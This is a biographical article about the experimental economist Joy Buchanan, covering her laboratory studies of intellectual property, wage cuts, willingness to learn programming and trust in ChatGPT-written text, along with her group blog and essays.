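# Joy Buchanan: experimental economist at Samford University and blogger

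## Education, academic career and the group blog

Joy Buchanan is an American experimental economist. She studies decisions about pay, property and work by having people make them for real money. She is an associate professor of quantitative analysis and economics at the Brock School of Business at Samford University, a Christian university in Birmingham, Alabama, and writes regularly for the group blog Economist Writing Every Day.

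Buchanan is probably best known outside economics for a 2024 paper, written with Stephen Hill and Olga Shapoval, on ChatGPT's citations of works that don't exist. The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, according to her Samford University faculty profile. The first journal article listed on her page on RePEc, an index of economics research, is a 2014 experiment on intellectual property, and none of the articles listed before 2024 is about AI.

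### From Chapman to Samford

Buchanan comes from New Jersey and earned her first two degrees at Chapman University in California. She has a BA in economics and screenwriting and an MS in economic system design, which studies how the rules of a market or an institution change what people do in it. Samford's profile gives no years for either degree, but in Economist Writing Every Day's *Free download* (2022) she wrote that the Great Recession happened when she was an undergraduate, so the BA probably dates from around 2010. By 2012 Chapman's Economic Science Institute had issued two working papers with her name on them, one on auctions and one on protecting intellectual property.

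The recession also led Buchanan to study employment in downturns, which she recalled "seemed like THE problem to work on". She pursued the subject in a doctorate at George Mason University in Virginia under the economist Daniel Houser. In *Three Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* (2017), she reviewed research on why employers seldom cut wages in a recession, tested one explanation in the laboratory, and used the same laboratory methods to study how protecting intellectual property encourages innovation.

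She was writing for non-economists long before she had a blog. In December 2016, as a PhD fellow of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason, she used cookies to explain the supply curve in a piece for Students For Liberty. FEE's *Joy Buchanan*, a short biography from her sixth year as a doctoral student, mentions her book chapter with the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith on fiscal discipline. Kennedy (2017), which announced her appointment at Samford, also mentions a book about Nicodemus, a New Testament figure, and a humorous website that taught economics through cat memes.

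Samford hired her as an assistant professor, and she started in August 2017. Black (2023) reported that she earned tenure and became an associate professor in April 2023. The business school gave her its Gerow Hodges Research Award the same year. She has mainly taught data analytics since she started, along with some economics. In *Teaching with SAS Viya*, an early post on Economist Writing Every Day, she described running an advanced undergraduate course in the autumn of 2020, when Covid kept students out of the computer labs. She chose software that they could use from their own computers without coding. She concluded that coding and data analysis are separate skills, and that teaching one takes some class time away from the other. She later ran an experiment on who is willing to learn programming.

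The National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, supported Buchanan's experiments on how employers and workers respond to recessions, according to Kennedy.

The other is Emergent Ventures, a programme of fellowships and grants. The Mercatus Center (2018) launched it in July 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, and the economist Tyler Cowen has led it since then. Houser, by 2025 the chair of George Mason's economics department, praised it for "rapid decisions and taking an occasional risk" in George Mason University's *Cowen named inaugural TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2025). Buchanan was in the first group of winners. Cowen listed the winners in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures grant recipients, the first cohort* (2018), without giving the amounts, and wrote that her grant was for experimental research on why people become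 entrepreneurs and start companies. He warned that the descriptions were in his own words.

No article on Buchanan's RePEc page has a title matching that description. The closest match may be her 2022 study of who trains for programming jobs. Cowen introduced it in the Marginal Revolution post *Willingness to be Paid* as the work of an Emergent Ventures winner, but did not say that the grant had paid for it.

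### The experimental method

Buchanan learned experimental economics from people close to its origin. Vernon Smith shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for making laboratory experiments a standard tool of the discipline. According to his CV, he was at George Mason from 2001 to 2008 and at Chapman from then on. Bart Wilson, her co-author on the intellectual property experiment, spent seven years at George Mason's centre for experimental economics, ending in May 2008, and then went to Chapman, according to his CV. Buchanan moved in the opposite direction, from Chapman to George Mason.

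An economic experiment is a controlled study in which people's choices affect their pay. In a typical session, the participants, often students, sit at computers and read the rules of a small artificial economy. They then make decisions over several rounds that earn them tokens. At the end, the experimenter exchanges the tokens for dollars at a rate everyone knows in advance.

Paying participants gives their choices financial consequences, which survey answers lack. Buchanan's dissertation starts from this limitation of surveys. Managers had told interviewers that wage cuts would hurt morale and productivity, but they had nothing at stake in being right. Payment also lets the experimenter know roughly what each person is trying to achieve. Outside the laboratory, an economist has to guess how much a buyer values a good, but an experimenter can set that value at eight dollars by promising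 the buyer eight dollars for every unit bought. Smith called this induced value. The same method works for beliefs, and in one of her studies Buchanan paid people for accurate guesses about what others had done.

Most such experiments have more than one version, or treatment. Treatments differ in one chosen feature, so that the experimenter can trace a difference in behaviour to that feature. In the wage experiment with Houser, for example, every version includes a recession but only one adds inflation. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants could pick their treatment, cautious or generous people might favour one, and the experimenter could no longer tell the effect of the treatment from the effect of the people in it. Assigning participants at random roughly balances such traits across treatments, and the balance gets closer as the groups grow. A single run can still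 mislead. Buchanan ran the programming study three times with slightly different groups of participants, as she explained in Economist Writing Every Day's *Willingness to be Paid Treatments*.

The main drawback of the laboratory's control is a loss of realism. A laboratory can produce events that are scarce in ordinary data, such as cuts to the dollar amount of a worker's wage, which employers rarely make. But a laboratory recession is a change in the numbers on a screen, and the jobs end the same day. Buchanan seems well aware of this. In her 2020 Economist Writing Every Day post *If wages fell during a recession*, she put "workplace" and "good morale" in quotation marks when she described her own participants. A well-run experiment gives good evidence that a feature changed behaviour, and in which direction, under the rules of that game, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect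 in a firm, where people have rent to pay and colleagues they have known for years.

The results of a study also depend on who takes part. When Buchanan polled her Twitter followers about their work habits in 2020, she said she could claim at most to have learned something about professionals who check Twitter regularly. An experiment on students at one university has a similar limit, and random assignment does not remove it because it only balances the participants across groups.

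She is bolder in essays than in journal articles. In *Can I Borrow Your Reference Point?* she introduced a piece for the magazine *Works in Progress* that built on a laboratory finding about reference points. A reference point is the level, such as last year's wage, against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. Participants tended to assume that other people shared their reference point, and so predicted others' choices badly. From this she suggested that political opponents would get along better if they learned each other's life stories. She acknowledged that the journal article had not drawn the connection so explicitly, and that some readers might find the conclusion too optimistic. The conjecture is reasonable, but predicting strangers' choices for money is very different from arguing about politics.

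### Economist Writing Every Day

The blog, Economist Writing Every Day, dates from the late summer of 2020. The web address of its About page includes the date 23 August 2020, and Buchanan was posting by September, often several short notes a week on teaching, podcasts and other things she had noticed.

Buchanan very probably founded Economist Writing Every Day, although its About page does not name a founder. The best evidence comes from James Bailey, a health economist at Providence College, who thanked "Joy for the chance to join the blog" in his first post in May 2021 and referred to "Joy's idea with this site" in 2023. Bailey does not mention a co-founder. Several people were posting by December 2020, and one post from that month mentions "Jeremy and Doug", evidently Jeremy Horpedahl and Doug Norton.

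Horpedahl, of the University of Central Arkansas, became one of six regular writers. The others are Joy Buchanan, Bailey, Michael Makowsky of Clemson University, Zachary Bartsch of Ave Maria University, and Scott Buchanan, an inventor with more than 100 US patents. Norton, Darwyyn Deyo, Vincent Geloso and Santiago Gangotena write occasionally. Bailey and Joy Buchanan have both said that they post about once a week, and at roughly that pace six people can meet the schedule of "(just about) every day" given on the About page. The blog is free to read, takes donations, and sells a few shirts and mugs. Some carry a joke about an "epsilon delta sorority", after the Greek letters that Joy Buchanan and her housemates struggled with in graduate mathematics.

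The authors have given two reasons for posting so regularly, one of which concerns readers. In *Always Be Posting* (2023), on Economist Writing Every Day, Bailey quoted the journalist Max Read, who holds that success online depends more on regularity than on intelligence or novelty. Read believes the demand for things to read is so large that a writer loses almost nothing by publishing too much. Bailey also cited Cowen's similar remark that nobody can be overexposed on the internet, because readers pick and choose.

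The other reason is about the writer, and Buchanan gave it in the passage that Bailey quoted. She said that writing and thinking are the same activity, an idea she credited to David Perell, a writer in the same first group of Emergent Ventures winners. A person who thinks for a living therefore loses no time by writing. In May 2021 she had also called the blog a "commitment device", the economist's term for a way people bind themselves to do what they might otherwise put off.

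A reader commented under Bailey's post that if everyone followed the advice, they would end up in a race in which noise drowned out the content. Bailey agreed that this could happen and thought it had happened at the content farms of the early 2010s. He defended the advice on the grounds that practice improves writing. He said weekly posting had made him write much more at about the same average quality, and he could perhaps manage two posts a week, but daily posts would force him to lower the quality or drop other responsibilities. That is a fairly good argument for a group blog, which gives readers something new each day without any one member having to write daily.

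Buchanan replied to Bailey in March 2023 with *Be Posting Always*, a post on Economist Writing Every Day. She had posted more often at first but found that once a week suited her, and she thought unpaid blogging ought to be fun. She was glad she had started before tenure but not when she was very young. She advised teenagers and undergraduates to try out ideas on people they trust, or in a paper journal, before putting them online.

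She also liked being able to "put a stake down" and come back to it years later. In 2021 she had told parents that fantasy stories would serve small children better than games that teach programming, because adults would one day need to understand technologies that nobody yet understood. She thought ChatGPT was making that look right sooner than she had expected. Her other example was a defence of Disney World against the columnist Ross Douthat, who later visited and was impressed. She presented both as posts that had "turned out well", so they are weak evidence of how often her predictions come true. She called the blog "a kind of experiment", but it has no comparison group, so nobody knows what its authors would have written without it.

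Buchanan also uses the blog to explain her papers in plain language and to share free copies. In January 2023 she posted there about false citations from ChatGPT, the subject of the paper that the Wall Street Journal later mentioned.

### Essays for other outlets

Buchanan also writes for two websites of Liberty Fund, an educational foundation in Indiana. Her essays for AdamSmithWorks use Adam Smith to discuss productivity, the trade in second-hand clothes and, in two essays, Taylor Swift. Her work on clothing led to an appearance on an Al Jazeera talk show in spring 2025. She recounted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Research on Big Questions April 2025* (2025) that she took the economist's side, arguing that fast fashion has benefits for consumers, and suggested durability labels and using AI to sort waste. That May she led an online Liberty Fund discussion called "Artificial Intelligence: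 Doom or Bloom?", with one week of readings on AI's dangers and one on its promise.

Her other Liberty Fund outlet, Econlib's blog EconLog, published seven of her posts between December 2024 and May 2026, including one on the AI company Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the first, *David Hume's Wisdom in the Age of AI*, she makes a claim about how far AI can go.

The essay begins with Hume's view that people learn matters of fact from experience, not pure reason, so what they know is never more than probable. Buchanan argued that language models are in a similar position, because they learn statistical patterns from text and sample from the probabilities they have learned, rather than looking up established facts. Confident falsehoods are therefore a consequence of how the models work, and users should consider this when deciding how much to trust them. She compared the trouble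 models have with unfamiliar situations to Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

Buchanan argued that if models learn from experience, they are limited by how much of it is available, and human-written text will soon run out. AI might therefore be close to its limits, however much money and energy companies use. She thought this might comfort people who fear that AI threatens human survival, and ought to worry anyone who expects it to drive economic growth for decades. In *David Hume’s Wisdom in the Age of AI* (2024), published on Economist Writing Every Day, she made the point conditional on models learning from experience and being able to observe only so many data points.

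The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. It is a sound account of why a language model can be fluent and wrong, though the Hume line that she quotes, "All knowledge degenerates into probability", comes from a passage about mathematical proof, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. The second half owes little to Hume. Knowledge can keep growing even if it is only probable, so the forecast depends on the supply of text, which Buchanan said would run out if developers used only what humans have written. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which produces new experience without new human text, and the models kept improving quickly in the two years after the essay appeared.

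## Laboratory experiments on property, fairness and wages

### Copying and the market in colours

For Buchanan's first published experiment, *An experiment on protecting intellectual property* (2014), she and Bart Wilson built a small economy to see whether protecting intellectual property leads people to create it. Most physical goods are rivalrous. If one person eats a loaf, nobody else can. A song or a formula is non-rivalrous, since copying it leaves the original intact. Copying benefits the people who get the copies, but the creator may be unable to recover the cost of creating. Patents and copyright let creators charge for copies, but then fewer people use the work.

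Participants could make ordinary rivalrous goods on their screens or go to a virtual studio and create colours, which were non-rivalrous. Going to the studio left less time for ordinary production. Some colours were worth far more than others, and nobody knew the odds of finding a valuable one, so the search took both luck and skill. Participants talked in a chat room, traded, and earned cash. Creators had protection for their colours in one treatment, while in the other anyone could resell or remake a colour someone else had discovered.

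Creators made substantial profits with protection, and copying was rampant without it. But Buchanan concluded in her dissertation that protection was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for generating wealth, because some protected groups never developed much of a trade in colours and some unprotected groups did. A rank test comparing six protected sessions with six unprotected ones gave a one-sided p-value of 0.20, which is not statistically significant. The test statistic implies that the protected session came out ahead in 24 of the 36 possible pairings. This is weak evidence that protection helped, and a test with only six sessions on each side could easily miss a moderate effect.

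Buchanan and Wilson attribute the differences between groups to individual entrepreneurs. This is plausible, but partly circular if they identify entrepreneurs by their success. The six entrepreneurs in the first twelve sessions had taken part in between 4 and 41 earlier experiments, so practice may explain some of their apparent enterprise. One participant without protection found a colour worth 40 cents, boasted about it in the chat room and never sold it.

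Because a group might lack an entrepreneur, Buchanan and Wilson ran further sessions in which the rules changed partway through. The study's only explicit objection to piracy came in these sessions, from a creator who had lost protection and told the others to "stop re-selling my colors or ill stop making and no1 will have". Buchanan recounted in *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023) that participants who had never had protection did not call copying theft. In Wilson's earlier experiments with rivalrous goods, participants had accused each other of stealing even though the instructions never used the word.

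### When inventions build on each other

Each colour in Buchanan and Wilson's economy was a finished product, but many real inventions are also used to develop later ones. A fee for using the earlier invention can discourage the later one. In *Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation*, Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues (2015) tested this with a game resembling Scrabble. *Research Policy* published the study in 2016.

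They put 192 people at the University of Göttingen into groups of four for 25 periods. Each person started with 75 tokens, worth €9, and could buy random letters at 2 tokens each. A player could make a new three-letter word or add one letter to a word already on the board. Either way, the player received the value of every letter in the resulting word. Turning "cat" into "chat" therefore paid 9 tokens, although the added "h" was worth only 4. In half the groups, creators could charge a licence fee of up to 100% of the value of their contribution. With a 60% fee on "cat", which was worth 5 tokens, the player who made "chat" paid 3 tokens and kept 6.

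Fees reduced the net value that groups created. Without a chat room, groups averaged 288 tokens when extensions were free and 205 when creators could charge for them. With a chat room, the averages were 252 and 189, a difference that was only weakly significant. Groups bought about as many letters under either rule, but with fees they built fewer extensions on each new word. Players also passed up extensions that would have paid them well even after the fee. The average fee a group charged had no clear relation to its output, so people seem to have disliked paying any fee.

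The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the colour economy, a copier could sell the same product as the creator and take the creator's customers. In the word game, nobody could resubmit an existing word, and inventors were paid immediately whether or not they had rights over it. The game therefore leaves out most of the usual case for intellectual property, that copying wipes out the inventor's reward, but keeps the main drawback. It is good evidence that fees can get in the way of follow-up work. Brüggemann and colleagues extended their conclusion to pharmaceuticals, which seems a stretch, because a drug can cost a great deal to develop and little to copy.

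They in turn criticised search tasks like the colour studio for leaving out creativity, since some require only luck and enough attempts to find the right combination. The complaint about realism is fair, though Buchanan and Wilson's participants did need some skill.

In *Intellectual property reform in the laboratory*, Benslimane, Crosetto and colleagues (2023) later had groups of three play a similar word game twice, first with fees and then usually without. Output again rose when fees were removed, though with lower statistical significance. This is not an independent replication, because Crosetto worked on both studies, and practice may explain some of the gain. The players who voted to keep fees had earned the most from royalties but were not the best at making words.

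Benslimane and colleagues list the colour experiment among studies that found no effect of intellectual property on innovation. Brüggemann and colleagues wrote that creation in the experiment was highest in the protected treatment. Both descriptions can be right if protected groups created somewhat more, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### Is copying stealing?

Buchanan and Wilson have since returned to the moral side of the question in the working paper *You Wouldn't Steal a Car*, which Economist Writing Every Day summarized in 2026. The title comes from a film-industry advertisement that compared piracy to car theft. Participants moved avatars around a virtual world containing "seeds", which a player lost when someone took them, and "discs", which others could copy while the owner kept the full value. Players called taking seeds stealing and urged each other to stop,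 but they never told anyone to stop copying discs. Buchanan quoted one player's reasoning in Econlib's *everyone take copies*: "ok so disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies".

She concluded from this that people do not intuitively see piracy as a crime, and that it will be hard to make pirates feel guilty. She also suspects that companies have moved to subscriptions partly because they expect customers to share anything they own outright. The first conclusion fits the earlier colour experiment, where copying drew only one complaint even though it could cost the creator sales. But each disc kept its creator's colour, so nobody could pass off another player's work as their own. That may matter a lot, because Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) trace people's intuitions about intellectual property to fairness in reputation. If they are right, players might have objected strongly to a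 copier who took the credit. Buchanan noted that language models often draw on writers' work without crediting them, but her design did not test uncredited copying.

### Judging from someone else's starting point

In the property experiments, participants had to decide what they owed one another. *My reference point, not yours* (Buchanan, 2020) examines an earlier step, working out how a situation looks to the other person.

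Buchanan gave a few participants $6 and others $1, then offered them a risky investment. Nobody could leave with less than $1. Those with $6 tended to avoid the risk, while those with $1 took it more often. Participants then guessed what the others had chosen and could earn up to $12 for being right. The $6 players guessed that everyone had been cautious, even though they had been told that most people had not received $6. The $1 players guessed that everyone had taken the risk.

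When she then asked only about the people who had started with $1, the $6 players correctly predicted that these people would take the risk. So they could reason about another person's position but had failed to do it unprompted. Participants also took a cognitive test, and Samford University's *Buchanan's Article Selected for Publication* reports that the results are evidence that the players were not simply confused. The finding fits older work in psychology, in which owners and buyers of the same object each overestimated how similar the other's valuation was to their own.

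The experiment's evidence about reference points in particular is less clear. A reference point affects choices because falling below it is painful, which is how Buchanan explained the caution of the $6 players. But the $1 players had nothing to lose, so they should accept the gamble whether or not losses feel worse than gains. The difference in choices could therefore come partly from the different stakes. The difference in predictions is more informative, because everyone was trying to predict the same group, with money at stake. Participants also learned from the prompt which fact about the other person mattered, whereas in ordinary life people usually have to find that out for themselves.

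### Sharing money

Several of Buchanan's other experiments are about fairness. The standard tool is the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to split money with another. The recipient cannot respond, so any gift has to come from generosity, habit or concern about looking bad. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), with Matthew McMahon, Matthew Simpson and Bart Wilson, added a camera to the game. *Other People's Money* (2022), with Gavin Roberts, concerned preferences for equality within groups. *Effort Transparency and Fairness*, with Elif Demiral and Ümit Sağlam, is about the role of visible effort in judgements of fairness. RePEc lists it as published in *Public Choice* in 2025.

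### Why employers avoid pay cuts

Employees, unlike recipients in a dictator game, can respond to how they are treated. This may help explain why many firms lay people off in a recession instead of cutting pay, which has long puzzled economists. When demand for a product drops, its price usually falls until buyers take what is on offer, so wages should likewise fall until firms want to keep all their workers. During the recession of the early 1990s, the economist Truman Bewley asked employers and others in the labour market why this didn't happen. Managers told him that the damage to morale would cost more than a pay cut would save.

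Pay is not completely rigid. *Wage Adjustment in the Great Recession* reports "surprisingly frequent" cuts in nominal wages (the amount of money paid) in British payroll records. Real wages (what that money will buy) tend to fall in recessions. Inflation makes real wages easy to cut. If prices rise by 10% and an employer leaves nominal wages unchanged, real wages fall by about 9% without the employer announcing a cut.

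To test the managers' explanation, Buchanan and Daniel Houser used a gift-exchange game, which she described in *Results on stability and gift-exchange* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2021). The employer first guarantees a wage, and the worker then chooses how much effort to give. Effort costs the worker something and benefits the employer, who cannot punish shirking. Purely selfish workers would do the minimum, and employers who foresaw this would pay as little as possible, leaving both sides poorer than they could be. But in experiments since the 1990s, many workers have repaid good wages with effort.

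In Buchanan and Houser's version, each employer set a wage that the worker received for three rounds, which gave the worker a reference point. A recession then shrank the total available to the pair by 10%, and the employer could cut the wage or hold it.

The table shows one such round. Only the 10% shock comes from the experiment; the other figures are invented. Suppose full effort, counted as 1, produces work worth 200 tokens to the employer. Before the recession, the worker gives effort of 0.5 for a wage of 60 tokens, so the employer keeps 0.5 × 200 − 60 = 40 tokens. In the recession, full effort produces work worth only 180 tokens.

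| After the downturn | Wage | Effort | Value of the work | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage held | 60 | 0.5 | 90 | 30 |
| Wage cut by 10%, effort unchanged | 54 | 0.5 | 90 | 36 |
| Wage cut by 10%, effort falls | 54 | 0.4 | 72 | 18 |

With these numbers, the cut is profitable only if effort stays above about 0.47, so a fairly small loss of goodwill cancels the saving.

Buchanan and Houser report that about half the employers cut wages anyway and lost money as a result. Workers who had been making a moderate effort reduced it sharply after a cut, and the distribution of effort moved towards the minimum of 0.05. In the inflation treatment, tokens lost dollar value, so an employer who kept the nominal wage the same imposed a 10% real cut. Those real cuts had no significant effect on effort. Buchanan took this as a sign of "some nominal illusion", meaning that people pay more attention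 to the number on the pay slip than to what it buys.

Workers in the experiment retaliated against wage cuts, as the managers Bewley interviewed had feared, but many of the laboratory employers cut wages anyway. Buchanan wrote on Economist Writing Every Day that she and Houser "did not observe wage rigidity" and wanted to study why. She saw only tentative evidence that employers who especially disliked losses were less likely to cut wages.

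The employers also chose whether to cut wages, so the cuts were not randomly assigned. An employer who cut may have been stingier from the start, or may have had a worker whose effort was already falling. Comparing each worker's effort before and after the cut reduces this problem but does not remove it. The same problem arises with inflation, where the workers who took a purely real cut were those whose employers chose not to change the nominal wage.

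### Other wage experiments and real firms

Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how employers set wages and how workers respond. Koch (2021), in *Can reference points explain wage rigidity?*, varied whether an initial contract could serve as a reference point. When it could, workers punished wage cuts even in recessions and wages became considerably more rigid, which Buchanan and Houser had not found. But in *On the downward rigidity of wages*, a similar experiment from the University of Passau, employers cut wages even more than the downturn warranted, and workers did not change their effort in response. Guido, Martínez-Marquina and Rholes, in *Reference Dependence and the Role of Information Frictions*, found that firms predicted workers' responses accurately and acted on their predictions almost optimally, unlike the employers who lost money in Buchanan and Houser's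 study.

Buchanan's 2021 post describes an experiment by Bejarano, Corgnet and Gómez-Miñambres in which the value of each completed task to the employer could fall from $0.60 to $0.20 through no fault of the worker. Cooperation weakened after bad shocks, and good shocks led to disagreement over how to share the gain.

These mixed results give no reliable figure for lost effort, but the idea that workers resent pay cuts is better supported, because there is also evidence for it from outside the laboratory. *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2010) reports a field experiment in which cutting pay lowered the output of people doing an actual job. The behaviour of the laboratory employers is probably a poorer guide to real managers. Buchanan and Houser's employers had only three rounds with a worker before the recession, whereas Bewley's managers had dealt with staff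 for years, so some of the employers may have made a mistake that experienced managers have learned to avoid.

Buchanan has drawn fairly cautious lessons for policy. In August 2022, when American wages were rising more slowly than prices, she wrote on Economist Writing Every Day that workers would be outraged if they lost the same purchasing power through a cut in their dollar pay. A reader asked whether lower real wages could soften a recession. She replied that falling prices after the Great Recession would have been a disaster because they would have forced painful cuts to nominal wages, but she called inflation "more of a mixed bag".

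Another reader asked why people would not prefer a pay cut to a layoff. Her experiment could not test this, because employers in it could only cut the wage or hold it. In a real recession, one worker may keep full pay because a colleague has lost a job. A version that also let employers dismiss workers would come closer to the question Bewley asked managers.

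## Experiments on programming work and on trust in ChatGPT

### Setting a price on an hour of programming

After the wage experiments with Houser, in which every worker already had a job, Buchanan studied whether people choose to take up a kind of work at all. Emergent Ventures funded the study, which *Labour Economics* published in 2022 as *Willingness to be Paid: Who Trains for Tech Jobs?* Computer jobs offered high wages, and Buchanan's 2021 working paper on the study cites an estimate that American employers' demand for computer workers exceeded supply by 17%. Most students were still choosing other careers, and Buchanan wanted to know whether they lacked confidence or just didn't want to write code.

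Students earned $7 for taking a 15-minute survey in a laboratory. It included an offer of a later job, an hour of programming in R, a language for data analysis. Before the job, they would have to do an hour of training for $5 and answer at least eight of ten quiz questions correctly. Pay for the programming hour could range from $15 to $85, in steps of $10. Each student either stated the lowest of these amounts they would accept, their reservation wage, or refused the job. Each student's pay was then drawn at random. Students who drew at least their stated minimum could get an invitation at the full amount drawn, and those who drew less heard nothing more.

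Students gain nothing by exaggerating under these rules, because the stated minimum does not set the pay. Suppose a student values the time and trouble at $40 and all eight amounts are equally likely. The honest answer is $45, the lowest listed amount above $40. Draws of $45, $55, $65, $75 and $85 leave the student $5, $15, $25, $35 and $45 better off, an average gain of $15.63 over all eight draws. Answering $65 loses the jobs at $45 and $55 without raising the pay for the others, which lowers the average to $13.13. Answering $25 also lowers it to $13.13, because the student might have to work an hour for $25 or $35, which is $15 or $5 too little.

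The penalty for answering too low was weaker in practice because students learned their pay before they had to return. They could ignore a poor offer, and some of those invited did stay away. The wages they stated may therefore be a little low. Buchanan accepted that her figures might overstate how many students would actually work, but she found that attendance did not depend on the size of the offer.

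She also asked each student for a reservation wage for counting the ones in a table of ones and zeroes. That job took as long as the programming but had no quiz. The counting wage gave her a rough price for the student's time, and the difference between it and the programming wage showed how much extra the student wanted for programming.

### Enjoyment, classes and encouragement

The first of the study's three runs, in the autumn of 2019, had 310 students from a large public university, although Buchanan had planned for 500 when she registered the study. The second, called High Stakes, had 153 participants at a private university nearby. Its task took two hours and paid between $5 and $145, but participants were not paid for training or for work that failed to meet the standard. The third run recruited people online, and its size is uncertain. Economist Writing Every Day's *Willingness to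 be Paid Paper Accepted* mentions about 100 more subjects, while a later post by Buchanan gives a total of 686 for all three runs, which leaves 223 for the third if the counts for the first two are unchanged.

Some students in the first two runs saw a message meant to encourage beginners, and others saw a sample quiz question with an explanation of the answer. These were the average reservation wages, leaving out people who refused the job at any price:

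| Treatment | First run | High Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | $23.80 | $46.20 |
| Encouraging message | $26.10 | $59.10 |
| Sample quiz question | $26.00 | $41.60 |

Counting the training, the two columns are closer than they look: students with no added message wanted about $14 an hour in the first run and about $15 in High Stakes. But a larger share refused the riskier job at any wage on offer, roughly one in six in High Stakes compared with 17 of the first 310 students.

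Enjoyment was the best predictor of who would program for less money. In the first run, students who said they did not enjoy programming, or did not expect to, asked for about $9 more to program than the others, after Buchanan controlled for differences such as sex and past training. The extra pay they wanted for programming instead of counting was also about $3 higher. In High Stakes, the difference in the programming wage was between $26 and $28. Ten students in the first run were willing to count but would not program at any price, and eight of them said they didn't enjoy programming.

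This is decent evidence that distaste for programming keeps some people away from it, but all the characteristics Buchanan measured and the treatments together explained only about 8% of the variation in how much extra students wanted for doing it. Students also answered the questions about enjoyment after naming their price, so a student who had just asked for $65 may have wanted to justify it.

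About half the students had taken a programming class, which made no significant difference to their reservation wage. The estimate is imprecise enough that a class could still have raised or lowered the wage by several dollars.

Men and women asked for nearly the same pay in the first run, $24.60 and $25.70 on average, and expected nearly the same quiz scores when they could earn a dollar for an exact prediction. Buchanan had expected a gap and ran the study again partly to see whether higher stakes would produce one. No gap appeared, though the sample was smaller and a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. Answers to the survey questions, which were not paid for accuracy, differed more. About four in ten women expected discrimination or harassment in a technology job, compared with one in ten men, and women were less likely to say they were confident with computers.

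Buchanan got the idea of encouragement from a Google survey in which women who studied computer science were more likely than other women to have been encouraged. Her first message ended "We believe you can do it!" and had no significant effect. The High Stakes version told students not to worry, because others without experience had passed. Students who read it asked for $13 more than those who didn't, and predicted 7.3 correct answers, compared with 8.1 for those who didn't read it. Perhaps the reassurance made the quiz sound like something to worry about. The evidence that the message backfired is tentative, because each treatment had about 50 people and the p-value for the wage difference was 0.051. The evidence that brief encouragement does little good is stronger, since neither version helped. Buchanan thought encouragement might work only when it comes from someone the student knows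 and trusts.

The sample quiz question didn't attract people either. Buchanan suggested that young adults might learn more from hearing about career paths than from seeing the technical basics, and later evidence supports that. In *Unwilling to Reskill?*, Delfino, Garnero and colleagues (2026) told jobseekers what different occupations pay, which raised both their stated interest in retraining and the amount of training they did.

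### From one hour to a career

Participants worked alone on a worksheet for an hour, so the experiment left out much of what makes a career attractive or unpleasant. A programmer has colleagues and a manager, may work late, and has to keep learning as old skills lose their value. Buchanan excluded these features on purpose to isolate the programming itself. The similar wages of men and women are evidence against the idea that women dislike code or doubt they can learn it, at least among students like these. They don't show whether women would want the same jobs as men. A reader of her blog proposed making the task a group project and varying the sex of the leader, which would directly test one of the missing features.

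In a policy paper with Henry Kronk, *The Slow Adjustment in Tech Labor*, Buchanan discussed drawbacks that the experiment had left out, including burnout and the constant threat of obsolescence. They recommended paying enough to compensate for the mental strain and exposing more young people to computing before college, because those who have attended a class or camp are more likely to major in computer science. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which past classes predicted nothing. Young people who sign up for a coding camp may already have been interested in computing.

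By 2026, software engineers' work had become mainly checking and maintaining AI-written code, though employers still needed them, according to Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. In The Independent's *‘Learn to code’ is dead*, Nicolas Genest, who runs a technology training company, said that years of experience in a particular programming language no longer mattered because AI writes better code. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, AI's effect on total employment has been small so far, but it may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling to find work.

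The shortage of coders that motivated Buchanan's study is a poor guide to the demand for coders in 2026. Her students learned basic commands and calculated simple statistics, tasks a language model now does in seconds. Someone who dislikes writing code might not mind reviewing it, and the reverse is just as possible, so the reservation wages would have to be measured again. Her more general finding, that people give up money to avoid work they don't enjoy, should hold up better.

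### Paying to check a paragraph

Buchanan's next experiment came out of ChatGPT's habit of inventing citations. She and William Hickman of George Mason University expected readers who knew about such errors to trust human writers more. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, and the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* published it the next year as *Do people trust humans more than ChatGPT?*

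*Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?* (Buchanan and Hickman 2023), an entry in a public registry of experiments, describes an experiment in which participants judged whether paragraphs were accurate. A person wrote some of the paragraphs and ChatGPT wrote the others. Some participants saw a label naming the author, while the rest saw no label and guessed who the author was. Of the 450 planned participants, 150 would see an AI label, 150 would see a human label, and about 75 would read each kind of paragraph without a label. The entry marks data collection as complete but leaves the final sample size blank.

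Participants could trust the paragraph, distrust it, or buy a fact-check. A correct verdict earned a bonus. As Buchanan explained on Economist Writing Every Day, the fact-check guaranteed a smaller bonus, so it made sense only for participants with doubts.

How unsure a reader should be before buying the fact-check depends on the two bonuses. If a wrong verdict earns nothing, a reader who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* times the full bonus. The fact-check pays better when *p* is lower than the smaller bonus divided by the full one. If, to use invented amounts, the full bonus is $4 and the bonus after a fact-check is $3, the threshold is 75%. A reader who is 60% sure expects $2.40 from a verdict and should buy the check, while one who is 90% sure expects $3.60 and should not. The same is true of a reader who is 90% sure that the paragraph contains an error, who should distrust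 it without buying the check.

Some people would buy the check even at 80%, giving up 20 cents on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of earning nothing. A purchase can therefore reflect risk aversion as well as doubt about the text. But with random assignment, risk aversion is unlikely to explain a difference between readers who saw a label and those who didn't.

Buchanan and Hickman's hypothesis was only partly right. Readers who saw no author labels trusted paragraphs more when they believed a human had written them. Those who saw labels trusted both kinds of author equally and bought more fact-checks, even when the label identified the author as human. They had become less sure of their ability to judge the paragraph.

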